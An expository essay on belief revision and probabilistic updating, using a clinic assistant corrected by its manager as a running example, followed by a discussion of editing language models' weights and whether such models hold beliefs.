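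DP2 makes sense only if the system remembers more than its current beliefs. For example, suppose two assistants have no view on when the clinic closes. One believes that parking is free, and the other believes only that parking is free if the clinic closes at 17:00. When the manager says 17:00, their belief sets become identical. If she then takes it back, DP2 requires the first assistant to keep believing that parking is free and the second to stop. No rule based only on their identical belief sets can do both. Michael Freund and Daniel Lehmann showed that DP2 contradicts the AGM postulates when K is just a set of sentences. Friedman and Halpern explain that the conflict disappears if K is the system's whole state, including its ranking of worlds.

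Even then, DP2 can cancel too much. Suppose the manager's first message was "we close at 17:00 and we now shut for lunch", and the assistant stored it as one sentence. "We close at 18:00" contradicts that sentence as a whole, so DP2 cancels the lunch closure too. *Parallel Belief Revision via Order Aggregation* (2025) considers a postulate for multi-sentence messages, under which any sentence nobody retracts is kept, but finds it too strong as a general rule. Whether the assistant should keep the lunch closure seems to depend on why the manager was wrong. She may have misremembered only the closing time, or she may have read both details from another clinic's notice.

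### When the smallest change forgets the most

Craig Boutilier's minimal revision applies the principle of minimal change to the ranking of worlds. After a correction, it moves the most plausible worlds that fit the correction to the front and leaves the rest in order. It meets all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates. Suppose the assistant starts with no view about either the closing time or whether the clinic's phone number has changed, and receives three messages:

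| Message | Most plausible | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We close at 18:00" | 18:00 with either number | 17:00 with either number | – |
| "Our phone number has changed" | 18:00, new number | 18:00, old number | 17:00 with either number |
| "Sorry, we close at 17:00" | 17:00 with either number | 18:00, new number | 18:00, old number |

The last message corrected only the closing time, but the assistant no longer knows which phone number is right. When it learned about the new number, it moved only one world, the one where the clinic also closed at 18:00. Among worlds where the clinic closed at 17:00, the old and new numbers were still tied. Darwiche and Pearl gave a similar example, which Friedman and Halpern use against Boutilier's method. Someone sees what looks like a bird, notices it is red, and then learns from an expert that it is a mammal. Under minimal revision, she no longer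 believes it is red.

This can undo the effect of a long series of messages, so the smallest change to the ranking can change the beliefs a great deal. If a correction contradicts something the system learned a week ago, and each later message was compatible with its beliefs when it arrived, the system behaves as if it had received none of the week's messages.

One remedy is a postulate called independence, which *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* (2026) extends to groups of agents. Under this postulate, an earlier correction survives a later one unless the later one alone would have led the system to believe the opposite. Being told "17:00" alone would not have made the assistant think that its phone number was unchanged, so the new number should survive. A method called lexicographic revision satisfies the postulate by moving every world that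 fits a message ahead of every world that doesn't. This changes the ranking more than minimal revision does, but it keeps the new phone number.

### What minimal revision can learn

Forgetting also limits what a system can find out over time. *Who is Afraid of Minimal Revision?* (Baccini, Christoff and colleagues, 2025) studies whether different revision methods eventually settle on the truth, given a long series of observations. The simplest failure it describes involves three possible worlds. In a clinic version, the three worlds are that a doctor works mornings only, afternoons only, or both. The assistant hears reports that she was in during a morning or an afternoon, but never that she was out.

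The assistant has to start by ranking both half-day options above "both". Otherwise, if she works mornings only, "mornings only" would never move ahead of "both", because every morning report fits either option. But if she does work both, a morning report moves "mornings only" to the front and an afternoon report replaces it with "afternoons only", so the assistant switches back and forth forever. An assistant that uses conditioning, which permanently eliminates every world that a report contradicts, gets the right answer after one report of each kind.

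Minimal revision does much better when the observations are more informative. Baccini and colleagues prove that it can learn any problem in which each possible world has a finite set of observations that together fit only that world. The system can start with all worlds equally plausible and wait until one is more plausible than the rest. Minimal revision therefore always works when there are finitely many worlds and the system can observe both that something is true and that it is false. If colleagues also report when the doctor is out, the assistant can learn her hours.

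Those guarantees assume that every observation is true. Baccini and colleagues also considered series with a finite number of errors, each later corrected. They show that in a problem with two yes-or-no questions, no initial ranking makes minimal revision reliable. The phone number example shows why. The manager corrected the error "We close at 18:00", but in the process the assistant lost a true belief about the number. Repeating "we close at 17:00" will never restore that belief, so someone would have to repeat the phone number too.

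Conditioning handles errors even worse, since one false report permanently eliminates the true world. Lexicographic revision still works if the initial ranking is suitable and someone eventually corrects every error. This is a good reason to prefer lexicographic revision to both minimal revision and conditioning when an overseer sometimes makes mistakes and fixes them. But these results are about idealised learners, and an overseer may never notice some errors.

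### When the source may be wrong

The success postulate requires the system to believe every correction it receives. Friedman and Halpern object that an agent can observe something without accepting it. They imagine a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a textbook and a lighter novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't give up her theory after one experiment, although she might after several.

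The success postulate is easier to defend if p is something the system has already decided to accept, but then the theory doesn't explain how the system made that decision. Friedman and Halpern argue that researchers should say what an observation is before choosing postulates. If observations are known to be true, the success postulate is reasonable, but a system could never receive "17:00" and then "18:00" as values for the same unchanging fact, because both can't be true. If observations may be false, the system has to weigh them against its existing beliefs, and success is no longer guaranteed.

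Several versions of AGM relax the postulate:

| Method | What happens to a correction |
|---|---|
| Semi-revision | The system accepts it only if it has more epistemic value than the beliefs it contradicts |
| Screened revision | The system rejects it if it contradicts a protected core of beliefs |
| Credibility-limited revision | The system accepts it only if it is on a list of credible sentences |
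| Selective revision | The system can accept part of it |

A protected core of beliefs is risky for a corrigible assistant, because the manager could not correct a mistake inside it. A list of credible sentences does not account for who says them. "We close at 17:00" should be credible from the manager but not from an anonymous patient. Friedman and Halpern's suggestion for unreliable sensors, which is to treat the reading as certain and the fact it reports as uncertain, would help here. The assistant could likewise record "the manager wrote that we close at 17:00" and decide separately whether to believe her.

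This would also let the assistant learn from the fact that someone sent the message. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern note that standard revision makes what they call a strong assumption, that an observation carries no information except that its content should be believed. For example, a trekker in Nepal who sees on television that it is raining in Boston learns about the weather, but may also learn that cable television is available in Nepal.

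The right change also depends on whether the assistant was wrong or the world changed. Researchers call the first case revision and the second update. If the clinic has always closed at 17:00, the assistant misinformed last month's patients. If the clinic shortened its hours this morning, last month's answers were correct, and the assistant should not revise its beliefs about them. The correction "We close at 17:00" fits both cases. Adding a date to each stored sentence lets the assistant distinguish them, but it still needs to know when the 17:00 closing time took effect.

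### Revising towards an explanation

When new information conflicts with their beliefs, people often revise those beliefs by looking for an explanation of the conflict. *Human-Aware Belief Revision* (Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) gives an example in which Alice believes that worried people have insomnia and that Charlie and Diana are worried. Bob tells her that Charlie doesn't have insomnia because he has a coping strategy. Alice could make an exception for Charlie, or she could drop the general rule and stop assuming that Diana has insomnia. Dropping the rule affects 4 of 6 simple conclusions, while making the exception affects 3.

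Vasileiou and Yeoh define an explanation-guided revision that allows both. The system adds the explanation to its belief base, then removes sentences until the base is consistent and still implies the fact Bob explained. It doesn't have to remove as few sentences as possible. This allows for the way people reason, but it brings back AGM's original problem of how to choose between the permitted revisions.

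In *How Do People Revise Inconsistent Beliefs?*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2025) tested how people handle such problems. In the first experiment, 62 participants explained conflicts between a new fact and what they had been told, and 83% of the classifiable explanations implied changing a general rule rather than a specific fact. In the second, another 60 participants received explanations from a source described as trustworthy, and 86% of their revisions changed a rule or made a broader change. Participants did almost the opposite of what Gärdenfors advises, which is to protect general laws. This is less surprising given that everyday rules about worry and concentration have many more exceptions than laws of nature.

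But changing a rule isn't necessarily a larger change than changing a fact. Classical revision of a belief base treats dropping the rule and dropping the fact as equally acceptable. The third experiment is a better test because it used statements about specific cases instead of general rules and counted how many statements the 60 participants changed.

| Problem | Changes needed | Average changes made | Revisions larger than necessary |
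|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of rule | 1 | 2.14 | 72% |
| Two kinds of rule, one contradicted | 1 | 2.87 | 65% |
| Two kinds of rule, both contradicted | At most 2 | 3.81 | 64% |

Overall, 67% of revisions were larger than consistency required, but some of these may have been justified. If one worried person can concentrate because of a coping strategy, others may have one too, so the explanation gives some reason to doubt every similar case. The 67% figure doesn't separate changes that the explanation supported from changes that went too far.

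The reason an overseer gives for a correction can narrow it as well as widen it. If the manager writes "we close at 17:00 because our evening receptionist has left", the assistant should also expect nobody to answer the phone at 17:45. If she writes "we close at 17:00 because of the power cut", the assistant should cancel today's 17:30 appointment but keep tomorrow's.

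## Revising degrees of belief

If a system holds its beliefs as credences instead of a list of sentences, a correction can slightly raise or lower many credences rather than delete a few sentences. Probability theory also determines exactly how much each credence should change, as long as someone can supply the starting probabilities.

### Believing the time or believing the manager

The standard rule is conditioning. When a system learns that E is true, its new credence in any claim H is its old credence in H given E, which Bayes' theorem lets it calculate:

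new P(H) = P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

As before, this eliminates the worlds where E is false, and it scales up the probabilities of the others in proportion.

The result depends on what the assistant takes E to be. Suppose again that the clinic closes at either 17:00 or 18:00, and that the assistant's credence in 17:00 is 0.1. If E is "the clinic closes at 17:00", that credence becomes 1, as the success postulate would require. If E is "the manager said 17:00", the assistant also has to consider how reliable she is. Say she would write "17:00" with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false. Then

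P(17:00 | she said so) = (0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) ≈ 0.68

The assistant's credence in 17:00 is now about 0.68, which is lower than 0.95 because the assistant started out at 9 to 1 against. The manager's message multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which takes them from 1:9 to 19:9. A message from a patient whose two probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4 would multiply the odds by only 1.5 and bring the credence to 0.14. If the manager sets the hours herself, 0.05 is much too high, and replacing it with 0.001 gives a credence of 0.99. The assistant therefore needs realistic estimates of how often each person is wrong about each subject, but not a separate list of credible sentences.

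The system also needs to track where each message came from. If the manager sends a second message saying "17:00", and her chance of error is independent each time, the system's credence in that time rises from 0.68 to 0.98. If the second message is an automatic copy of the first, the credence should stay at 0.68.

Conditioning on the message also lets an overseer take a correction back. If an assistant had given "17:00" probability 1 and the manager then wrote "sorry, it's 18:00", the formula would divide by zero. An assistant that conditioned on her first message can condition on the second too. Its odds on 17:00 fall by a factor of 19, which returns its credence to 0.1. This calculation treats the two messages as equally reliable, although a retraction probably deserves more trust than the message it replaces.

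### How one wrong time casts doubt on another

Conditioning can also show how much doubt the Saturday hours deserve if the assistant took all its times from one sheet. Suppose the sheet is out of date with probability 0.2. Each listed time is wrong with probability 0.4 if the sheet is out of date and 0.025 if it is current, and once the sheet's status is fixed, the errors are independent. Before any correction, the chance that a given time is wrong is

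0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.025 = 0.10

Now the assistant accepts for certain that the weekday time is wrong. An out-of-date sheet accounts for 0.08 of that 0.10, so

P(sheet out of date | weekday time wrong) = 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.8

P(Saturday time wrong | weekday time wrong) = 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.325

The Saturday time is now more than three times as likely to be wrong, although the manager never mentioned Saturday. This side belief is justified, because a wrong weekday time is evidence that the sheet is old. If the assistant learned the clinic's address elsewhere, the address is as likely to be right as before.

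With degrees of belief, the assistant can become more doubtful that the sheet is current without rejecting that belief, whereas a belief base has to either keep it or give it up. But the result depends on the starting numbers. If every error were an isolated misprint, with a 0.10 chance for each time, the probability that the Saturday time is wrong would stay at 0.10. The result also depends on what the manager says. If she adds that the sheet is this year's and the weekday time was a misprint, the probability for Saturday falls to 0.025, so her correction would make the assistant more confident about the Saturday time than it was before she wrote.

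If the assistant conditions on her message instead of accepting the new time as certain, its credence that the Saturday time is wrong changes less. The chance that the Saturday time is wrong is 0.325 if the weekday time is wrong and 0.075 if the weekday time is right. With a credence of 0.68 that the weekday time is wrong, the assistant's credence that the Saturday time is wrong is about 0.245.

### What the manager would otherwise have said

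These calculations assume that the manager's message gives the assistant no information about Saturday except through the weekday time. In *Updating Probabilities*, Grünwald and Halpern examine when a system can safely condition on the content of a message and ignore the process that produced it. One of their examples is the Monty Hall puzzle. A car is behind one of three doors, and a contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat. Conditioning on "the car is not behind door 3" makes doors 1 and 2 equally likely to hide the car. But the host had to open door 3 if the car was behind door 2, while he could have opened door 2 or door 3 if it was behind door 1. If he chooses at random when he has a choice, conditioning on his opening door 3 gives door 2 a probability of 2/3.

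Conditioning on a message's content alone works only when the message was equally likely in every possible world where that content is true. Statisticians call this condition "coarsening at random". It fails if the clinic's manager would probably also have mentioned a wrong Saturday time. The table assumes that the weekday correction is certainly right and that she never reports an error that isn't there.

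| Chance that she would have mentioned a wrong Saturday time | Chance that the Saturday time is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 |

If a manager reads the whole sheet and corrects one line, she has more or less approved the rest of it. Her correction can therefore justify less doubt about Saturday than the same four words would if she had only happened to notice a single error.

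Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition always holds when at most one of the possible messages can be true. A form with only the question "When do you close on weekdays?" would meet this requirement, because each answer excludes the others. Ordinary corrections usually don't, because "the weekday time is wrong" and "the Saturday time is wrong" can both be true, and the manager has to choose what to mention. For these, the assistant needs a larger set of possible worlds that includes what she would say in each situation, and it may be hard to know what to include.

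### Jeffrey's rule and relative entropy

Sometimes there is no clear statement to condition on. Suppose the manager leaves a handwritten note and the last digit of the hour is smudged. After looking at it, the assistant is 70% sure that the note gives the correct time as 17:00, but it can't describe exactly what in the smudge made it think so. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. The system divides the possibilities into mutually exclusive cases U₁, U₂ and so on, which together cover everything, and the experience gives each case a new probability α. For any other claim V,

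new P(V) = α₁ × P(V | U₁) + α₂ × P(V | U₂) + …

If the probability that the weekday time is wrong is revised to 0.7, the probability that the Saturday time is wrong becomes 0.7 × 0.325 + 0.3 × 0.075 = 0.25. Here 0.325 is the probability that the Saturday time is wrong if the weekday time is wrong, and 0.075 is the probability that it is wrong if the weekday time is right. The revision doesn't change the relative probabilities within each case.

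Jeffrey's rule doesn't determine the α values, which are easy to get wrong. They are the system's final credences and should already reflect its earlier view. A developer who set α to 0.95 because the manager is 95% reliable would ignore the assistant's initial doubts, and the Saturday figure would be 0.31 instead of 0.245.

Updating by minimum relative entropy applies to a wider range of information. It treats a correction as a constraint on the new probabilities. Among all the distributions P′ that meet the constraint, the system picks the one closest to its old distribution P, where closeness is measured by

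D(P′, P) = Σ P′(w) × log(P′(w) / P(w))

The sum covers every possible world w, and it is zero only if nothing changes. This is a probabilistic version of minimal change, and developers also use relative entropy as a penalty in training. As Grünwald and Halpern explain, the three rules fit inside one another:

| What the correction supplies | Rule |
|---|---|
| One claim is certainly true | Conditioning |
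| New probabilities for mutually exclusive cases that cover everything | Jeffrey's rule, which reduces to conditioning when one α is 1 |
| A more general constraint on the probabilities | Minimum relative entropy, which reduces to Jeffrey's rule for the constraints above |

A conditional probability is one example of a constraint that requires the third rule. The manager might write "if the sheet is out of date, there's a 75% chance that the Saturday time is wrong" without saying how likely it is that the sheet is out of date.

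### The Judy Benjamin problem

The best-known objection to minimum relative entropy also concerns a conditional probability. *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics* (van Fraassen, 1981) takes its main character from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin, a member of the Blue Army, is lost during war games. Half the area is Blue territory and half is Red, and each half contains a headquarters area and a Second Company area, so she gives each of the four regions a probability of 0.25. Before her radio fails, her own headquarters tells her that it doesn't know whether she is in Red territory, but that if she is, the probability is 3/4 that she is in the Red headquarters area.

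Most people think that this should change her credences only within Red territory. Minimum relative entropy also makes Blue more likely:

| | Before the message | Intuitive answer | Minimum relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red headquarters | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.351 |
| Red Second Company | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.117 |
| Blue | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.533 |
| Relative entropy from the old distribution | – | 0.065 | 0.063 |

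The formula shows where the shift comes from. Let b be the new probability of Blue. Once the constraint holds, the relative entropy, using natural logarithms, is

b log(b / 0.5) + (1 − b) log((1 − b) / 0.5) + 0.131 × (1 − b)

The first two terms measure the shift between Blue and Red, and their sum is smallest when b is 0.5. The last term measures the change in the odds inside Red from 1:1 to 3:1, and it is proportional to the new probability of Red. Making Red a little less likely reduces the last term by more than it increases the sum of the first two.

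A more extreme message causes a larger shift. If headquarters had said 7/8 instead of 3/4, the probability of Blue would rise to 0.58, and it approaches 2/3 as the stated probability approaches 1. Van Fraassen joked that Judy seems to indulge in wishful thinking, since she becomes more confident that she is safe as the warning about Red territory gets worse.

Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, add that Blue becomes more likely whenever headquarters gives odds that are not exactly even. If Judy knew that such a message was coming, she could predict that her credence in Blue would rise, and she seems to have no reason to wait for the message before raising it. McCutcheon, in *Regression to the Mean and Judy Benjamin*, describes this as a violation of reflection, the principle that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she expects to have after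 hearing from an expert.

### Should Blue have stayed at one half?

The intuitive answer also has a problem, which Peter Williams pointed out to van Fraassen. If headquarters had said that the probability was exactly 1, Judy would know that she was not in the Red Second Company area. Conditioning on that eliminates one of four equally likely regions and leaves three, two of them Blue, so her credence in Blue should be 2/3. Minimum relative entropy approaches this value as the stated probability approaches 1. A rule that always kept Blue at 1/2 would contradict ordinary conditioning. Van Fraassen came to think this might be the start of a defence of minimum relative entropy, and *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) also argues that intuitions about the case, properly analysed, support it.

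Grove and Halpern read the message as a true statement about what headquarters believes. Judy can expand her set of possible worlds to include what headquarters might believe, then condition on the message. They reject reading it as a constraint on Judy's own beliefs, because her conditional probability is 1/2 when headquarters sends it, so the message would be false as a statement about them. Judy starts out treating every possible assignment of headquarters' probabilities to the four regions as equally likely, and she assumes that headquarters would have reported its odds within Red whatever they were. Under these assumptions, the reported odds are independent of how likely headquarters thinks Blue is. Judy trusts headquarters, so her own credence in Blue is the average of the credences she thinks it might have, which stays at exactly 1/2 for any reported odds.

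Their answer to Williams is that headquarters can't report a probability to infinitely many decimal places, so "1" means "within a tiny margin of 1". Hearing that about the odds within Red isn't the same as learning that headquarters gives Red Second Company a tiny probability overall. Headquarters might give it a tiny overall probability because it is almost sure that she is in Blue territory, so hearing this would raise her credence in Blue to about 2/3, while a report about the odds within Red would not.

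McCutcheon accepts that the answer depends on how headquarters decides what to say, but finds Judy's starting assumption that every assignment is equally likely unrealistic. Under that assumption, she must think headquarters is over 390 times as likely to have a credence in Blue between 0.267 and 0.268 as one below 0.001. Yet if headquarters had good evidence that she was in Red territory, its credence in Blue would be close to zero. He argues that in the extreme case the right answer is somewhere between 1/2 and 2/3, and that the story has too little detail to determine it exactly.

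This seems to me​ the right place to leave the number itself, because the missing details matter more than the choice of formula.

Douven and Romeijn (2009), in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, take a simpler approach by including "the probability of Red stays the same" in the input. The new probabilities of Blue, Red headquarters and Red Second Company are then 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, and Jeffrey's rule can be used to update the other probabilities.

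They think the "if" part of a message should keep its probability in some cases but not others. In one of their examples, Sarah hears that if it rains tomorrow, she can't have drinks at a hotel, because a wedding party has booked the indoor area. This gives her no reason to think rain is less likely. In another, Kate hears that if Henry robbed a jeweller, he also shot him. She strongly doubts that Henry could shoot anyone, so she becomes more confident that he wasn't the robber. The two messages have the same form, and only background knowledge shows which belief should change.

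### Which distribution is closest?

The Judy Benjamin problem also shows that "closest" has no single meaning. Relative entropy is not symmetric, so swapping the old and new distributions in the formula produces a different measure. Another option, Hellinger distance, adds up the squared differences between the square roots of the probabilities. All three can claim to represent minimal change, but they give different answers for Judy:

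| Measure of distance | New probability of Blue |
|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 0.533 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.517 |
| Relative entropy with old and new swapped | 0.500 |

Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) argue in *Learning From Conditionals* that the swapped version is the best choice for someone who wants her credences to be as accurate as possible. They also hold that ordinary conditioning is the right response when a conditional is certain. Together, these views seem to leave Blue's probability at 0.50 for any stated probability below 1, then move it to 0.67 at exactly 1. Douven and Romeijn suggest a family of distances with adjustable weights, where a higher weight makes a region's probability harder to change. These weights play the same role as entrenchment in AGM, and the theory again doesn't specify where they come from.

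Grünwald and Halpern instead test whether a rule agrees with conditioning on the message in the larger set of possible worlds. Minimum relative entropy usually fails this test. Suppose the manager might send either of two messages, each giving one probability that the weekday time is wrong and another that the Saturday time is wrong. These cases overlap, because both times can be wrong. Minimum relative entropy cannot give the right answer for both messages except in special cases where Jeffrey's rule would have been enough. It does much better when the constraint is an average over many observations, as it is in many successful applications.

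The choice of encoding can create an unwanted side belief in the clinic's assistant too. Suppose the assistant treats the manager's message, "if the sheet is out of date, there's a 75% chance that the Saturday time is wrong", as a constraint. Minimum relative entropy raises that conditional probability from 0.4 to 0.75, but it also lowers the probability that the sheet is out of date from 0.20 to 0.16. The assistant therefore gives the weekday time a slightly higher probability because the manager warned it about Saturday. The swapped measure would leave the sheet's probability at 0.20. But the manager probably wouldn't have mentioned an out-of-date sheet unless she suspected that this one was, so an assistant that conditioned on her having sent the message might reasonably raise that probability above 0.20.

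## Why the right update is hard to specify for a neural network

Belief revision needs a starting point, such as an ordering of sentences, a ranking of worlds or a set of prior probabilities. Nobody has written one down for a language model, which holds what it has learned in its weights. Hase and colleagues argue that researchers who edit those weights have taken on the old problem of belief revision without settling what a correct result would be. They list 12 open problems in their preprint and 13 in the journal version, sorted into three groups: defining what an edit should change, building tests for it, and assuming that the network has editable beliefs at all.

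### What should follow from an edit

Two systems can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same correction if they started with different beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so seeing a green apple is evidence that all ravens are black. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects are still unseen. If the apple is the last unseen object and every raven so far was black, seeing it proves the claim, but if billions of objects are left, it adds almost no evidence.

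Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that accounted for a network's background beliefs. Suppose the clinic's assistant starts to doubt the Saturday hours after someone corrects the weekday time. It may have revised its beliefs badly, or it may have learned from its training text that clinics usually change all their hours at once. A tester who sees only the new answer can't tell whether the doubt is an unwanted side belief or a justified one.

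Other corrections remove one answer without supplying another. If a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed looking for the possible world most similar to our own, but it isn't clear which world that is here, so nobody can say what probability the network should give to "American" as Obama's nationality. Almost any edit of the form "it is not the case that X" leaves several possibilities open, as when the clinic's manager marks "18:00" as wrong and says nothing else.

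Overseers may also want to know whether they could change a system's most basic beliefs. The natural test is an edit that conflicts with nearly everything else the system has learned, such as "the moon is made of cheese", which Hase and colleagues suggest. If this were true, it would be unclear whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and whether someone told the public it was rock. The history of the solar system would also have to be different, and nobody can list all the consequences. A tester could check that the network accepts the edit but would not know the correct answers to questions about what follows from it.

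Edit requests lack context, so even everyday claims can be ambiguous. "Half of Americans are living paycheck to paycheck" may be true or false depending on whether the phrase covers someone with $20 left after paying for essentials or someone with $1,000 left. In conversation, people can agree on a definition first. Hase and colleagues also point out that we may want a model to resist some changes to its weights, such as fine-tuning that removes its safety guardrails. Accepting every edit is therefore too simple a standard for a corrigible system.

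Even with a clear standard, working out consequences takes time and computing power, so an AI agent with other work to do would have to stop somewhere, as people do. The clinic assistant should check whether the 17:30 slot still exists, but it probably doesn't need to work out how earlier closing affects the pharmacy's evening trade. At the time of the preprint, editing methods often needed no more than 20 to 40 steps of gradient descent. Hase and colleagues knew of no comparison that gave each method the same amount of computation, so one method could appear to propagate edits better only because it used more.

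### Tests that plant errors

Almost all the tests that Hase and colleagues reviewed replace a true answer with a false one, such as that the Space Needle is in London. An overseer usually wants to correct a mistake the model already makes, and an earlier study by Hase and others found that this is harder than inserting a falsehood. High scores on these tests may therefore overstate how well a method would fix real errors.

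Real errors are hard to collect because they differ from model to model. As models improve, their remaining errors are also on harder questions, where only an expert can say what the right answer implies. Researchers could instead teach a model about events after its training data ends. This gives them edits that are true and have known answers, but learning about a new event may not be much like correcting an old misunderstanding.

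Some answer keys are also poor. One popular test set lists "actor" as the only correct answer to a question about Tom Hanks's profession, although Hase and colleagues found 13 listed for him in a Google search. If a network switched from "actor" to "producer" after an unrelated edit, the test would count this as damage.

### Whose belief would the edit change?

A pretrained language model has learned from text by many people who disagree with each other. Jacob Andreas and others have argued that such a model is best understood as a simulator of agents. On this view, it represents the beliefs of whichever speaker would plausibly have written the current text, and has no beliefs of its own. A bare edit request then doesn't specify which speaker's beliefs should change. The clinic's assistant might learn to answer patients' questions with "17:00" and still write "18:00" when someone asks it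 to draft a notice in the style of last year's newsletter.

Another view treats the model as a database, which stores whatever people put into it and is not expected to be consistent. If two entries conflict, the people who maintain it are at fault, so the engineer who changes the closing time would also be responsible for changing the booking slots. In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argue that direct editing cannot be trusted as a systematic remedy for the shortcomings of language models. They discuss several alternatives, including systems that keep facts in a separate store and look them up. This makes a fact easier to replace, but the store may then contradict what the network learned in training.

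Both views become less convincing once developers have fine-tuned a model to give truthful, consistent answers. Hase and colleagues think such a model could have beliefs of its own, but nobody knows how close current training comes to producing them. This makes a failed edit hard to diagnose. The editing method may be bad, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may still be reproducing the disagreements in its training text.

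### What would count as a belief

In *Are language models rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) start by distinguishing holding information from believing it. Tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about animals. A state can also represent the world without being a belief. If someone who isn't the head chef of a French restaurant imagines that she is, she has made no mistake, but if she believes it, she has. Beliefs, unlike imaginings, are defective if they are false.

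By this standard, a model trained only to predict text probably has no beliefs, because the function of its internal states is to help predict the next word. It might even contain a false but simple representation of the world, which would not be a defect as long as it predicted the text well. Hofweber and colleagues think fine-tuning can change this. If developers reward truthful answers, being true can become part of the function of the model's internal states. A camera feed or training text chosen for being true might have the same effect.

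Hofweber and colleagues extend the argument to consistency. The world contains no contradictions, so a system that aims at truth should avoid them too, but text from the internet is full of contradictions and a pure text predictor should reproduce them. If the clinic's assistant were a pure text predictor, the norms of rationality wouldn't apply to it, so it would not be irrational for it to accept 17:00 as the closing time and still offer 17:30 appointments. Hofweber and colleagues themselves raise a weak point in the argument, which is that human raters can reward only what they think is true, and the manager's corrections have the same limitation.

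Other criteria concern how a state behaves more than what it is for. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions for an internal representation to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The use condition requires the model to draw on the representation when it produces an answer. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) uses a purely behavioural criterion, similar to one by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so, or says things consistent with it, when asked directly. An assistant that always gave the new closing time when asked could meet this criterion even if it booked patients in for 17:30.

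A test of "belief depth" would catch that failure. *Believe It or Not* (2025), summarised on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, tests whether a fact inserted into a model behaves like knowledge from pretraining. It checks whether the model uses the fact in related tasks, whether the model keeps to the fact through long reasoning and hostile argument, and whether the fact looks like genuine knowledge in the network's internal activity. The first check is close to a test of propagation, so a correction may have to spread to related tasks before it counts as a change of belief.

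### Predicting a model from a single number

Whether belief is a useful way to describe a model is partly an empirical question. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would produce the higher result. Each case had one unknown fact and 16 prompts about it. Some prompts asked how likely the fact was, and others asked for a decision or offered a bet.

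Smolin and Wilder then tried to explain all 16 responses with one number, z, between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's credence. For a yes-or-no decision, they assume

log-odds of "yes" = a + b × log-odds of z

with a and b fitted separately for each prompt, and b always positive. A higher credence must therefore always make "yes" likelier. They estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others.

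This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions scored roughly 0.8 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every response correctly. Scores were much lower for weaker models. Those models also responded differently to equivalent problems, and often needed to be more confident before saying yes if the choice was framed as a bet. These framing effects largely disappeared in the strongest model.

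This evidence is encouraging for corrections but incomplete. The results show that a capable model's answers about one question fit together, but each z concerns a single unknown fact, so they don't show whether its answers to different questions are consistent. An assistant could be perfectly coherent about the closing time, in words and in bets, and never connect it to the 17:30 slot. Smolin and Wilder also didn't edit any beliefs.

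Credences can vary between conversations with the same model. For two models, researchers sampled several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each one. About half the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A weight edit changes the starting point for every conversation, but part of the credence it is meant to correct may form only during the conversation.

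Sceptics can build on this. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) accepts that we can attribute beliefs to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour, but argues that a language model's beliefs are unstable and depend far more on context than those of people or animals. A model may also treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Sceptics have philosophical objections too, which no prediction score can answer. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that several leading theories imply that language agents, systems built around language models, have beliefs. It concedes that psychofunctionalists may disagree, because the internal workings of these agents differ so much from ours. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

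*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends the modest position that language models can have beliefs in an undemanding sense, much as animals can, without being conscious or thinking as we do. This sense of belief seems to be enough for correcting them, because an overseer needs to know which answers and actions will change together, whether or not the disposition that links them counts as a belief.

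### Two places to look for confidence

Even if a model has credences, it is hard to know where to read them. Its probabilities are for the next word or fragment of text, not for whole claims. Hofweber and colleagues suggest asking "Is it the case that p?" and comparing the total probability of all the ways of agreeing with that of all the ways of disagreeing:

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

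Suppose someone asks the clinic's assistant whether the clinic closes at 17:00. It gives "yes" and similar replies a probability of 0.48, "no" and similar replies 0.12, and evasive replies such as "please ring reception" 0.40. Excluding the evasive replies, its credence that the clinic closes at 17:00 is 0.48/(0.48 + 0.12), or 0.8. This formula measures only the model's answers, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

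Models can also put their confidence into words. Hase and colleagues point out that a model could express 80% confidence by giving "17:00" a probability of 0.8, or by being certain to write "17:00, I am 80% sure of it". Suppose an engineer tries to raise the assistant's confidence to 95% by setting the probability of "17:00" to 0.95. If the assistant expresses confidence through probabilities, this is the right change, although it may go on describing its confidence as before. If it expresses confidence in words, the edit lowers the probability of "17:00" from 1 to 0.95 and leaves the words "80% sure" in place.

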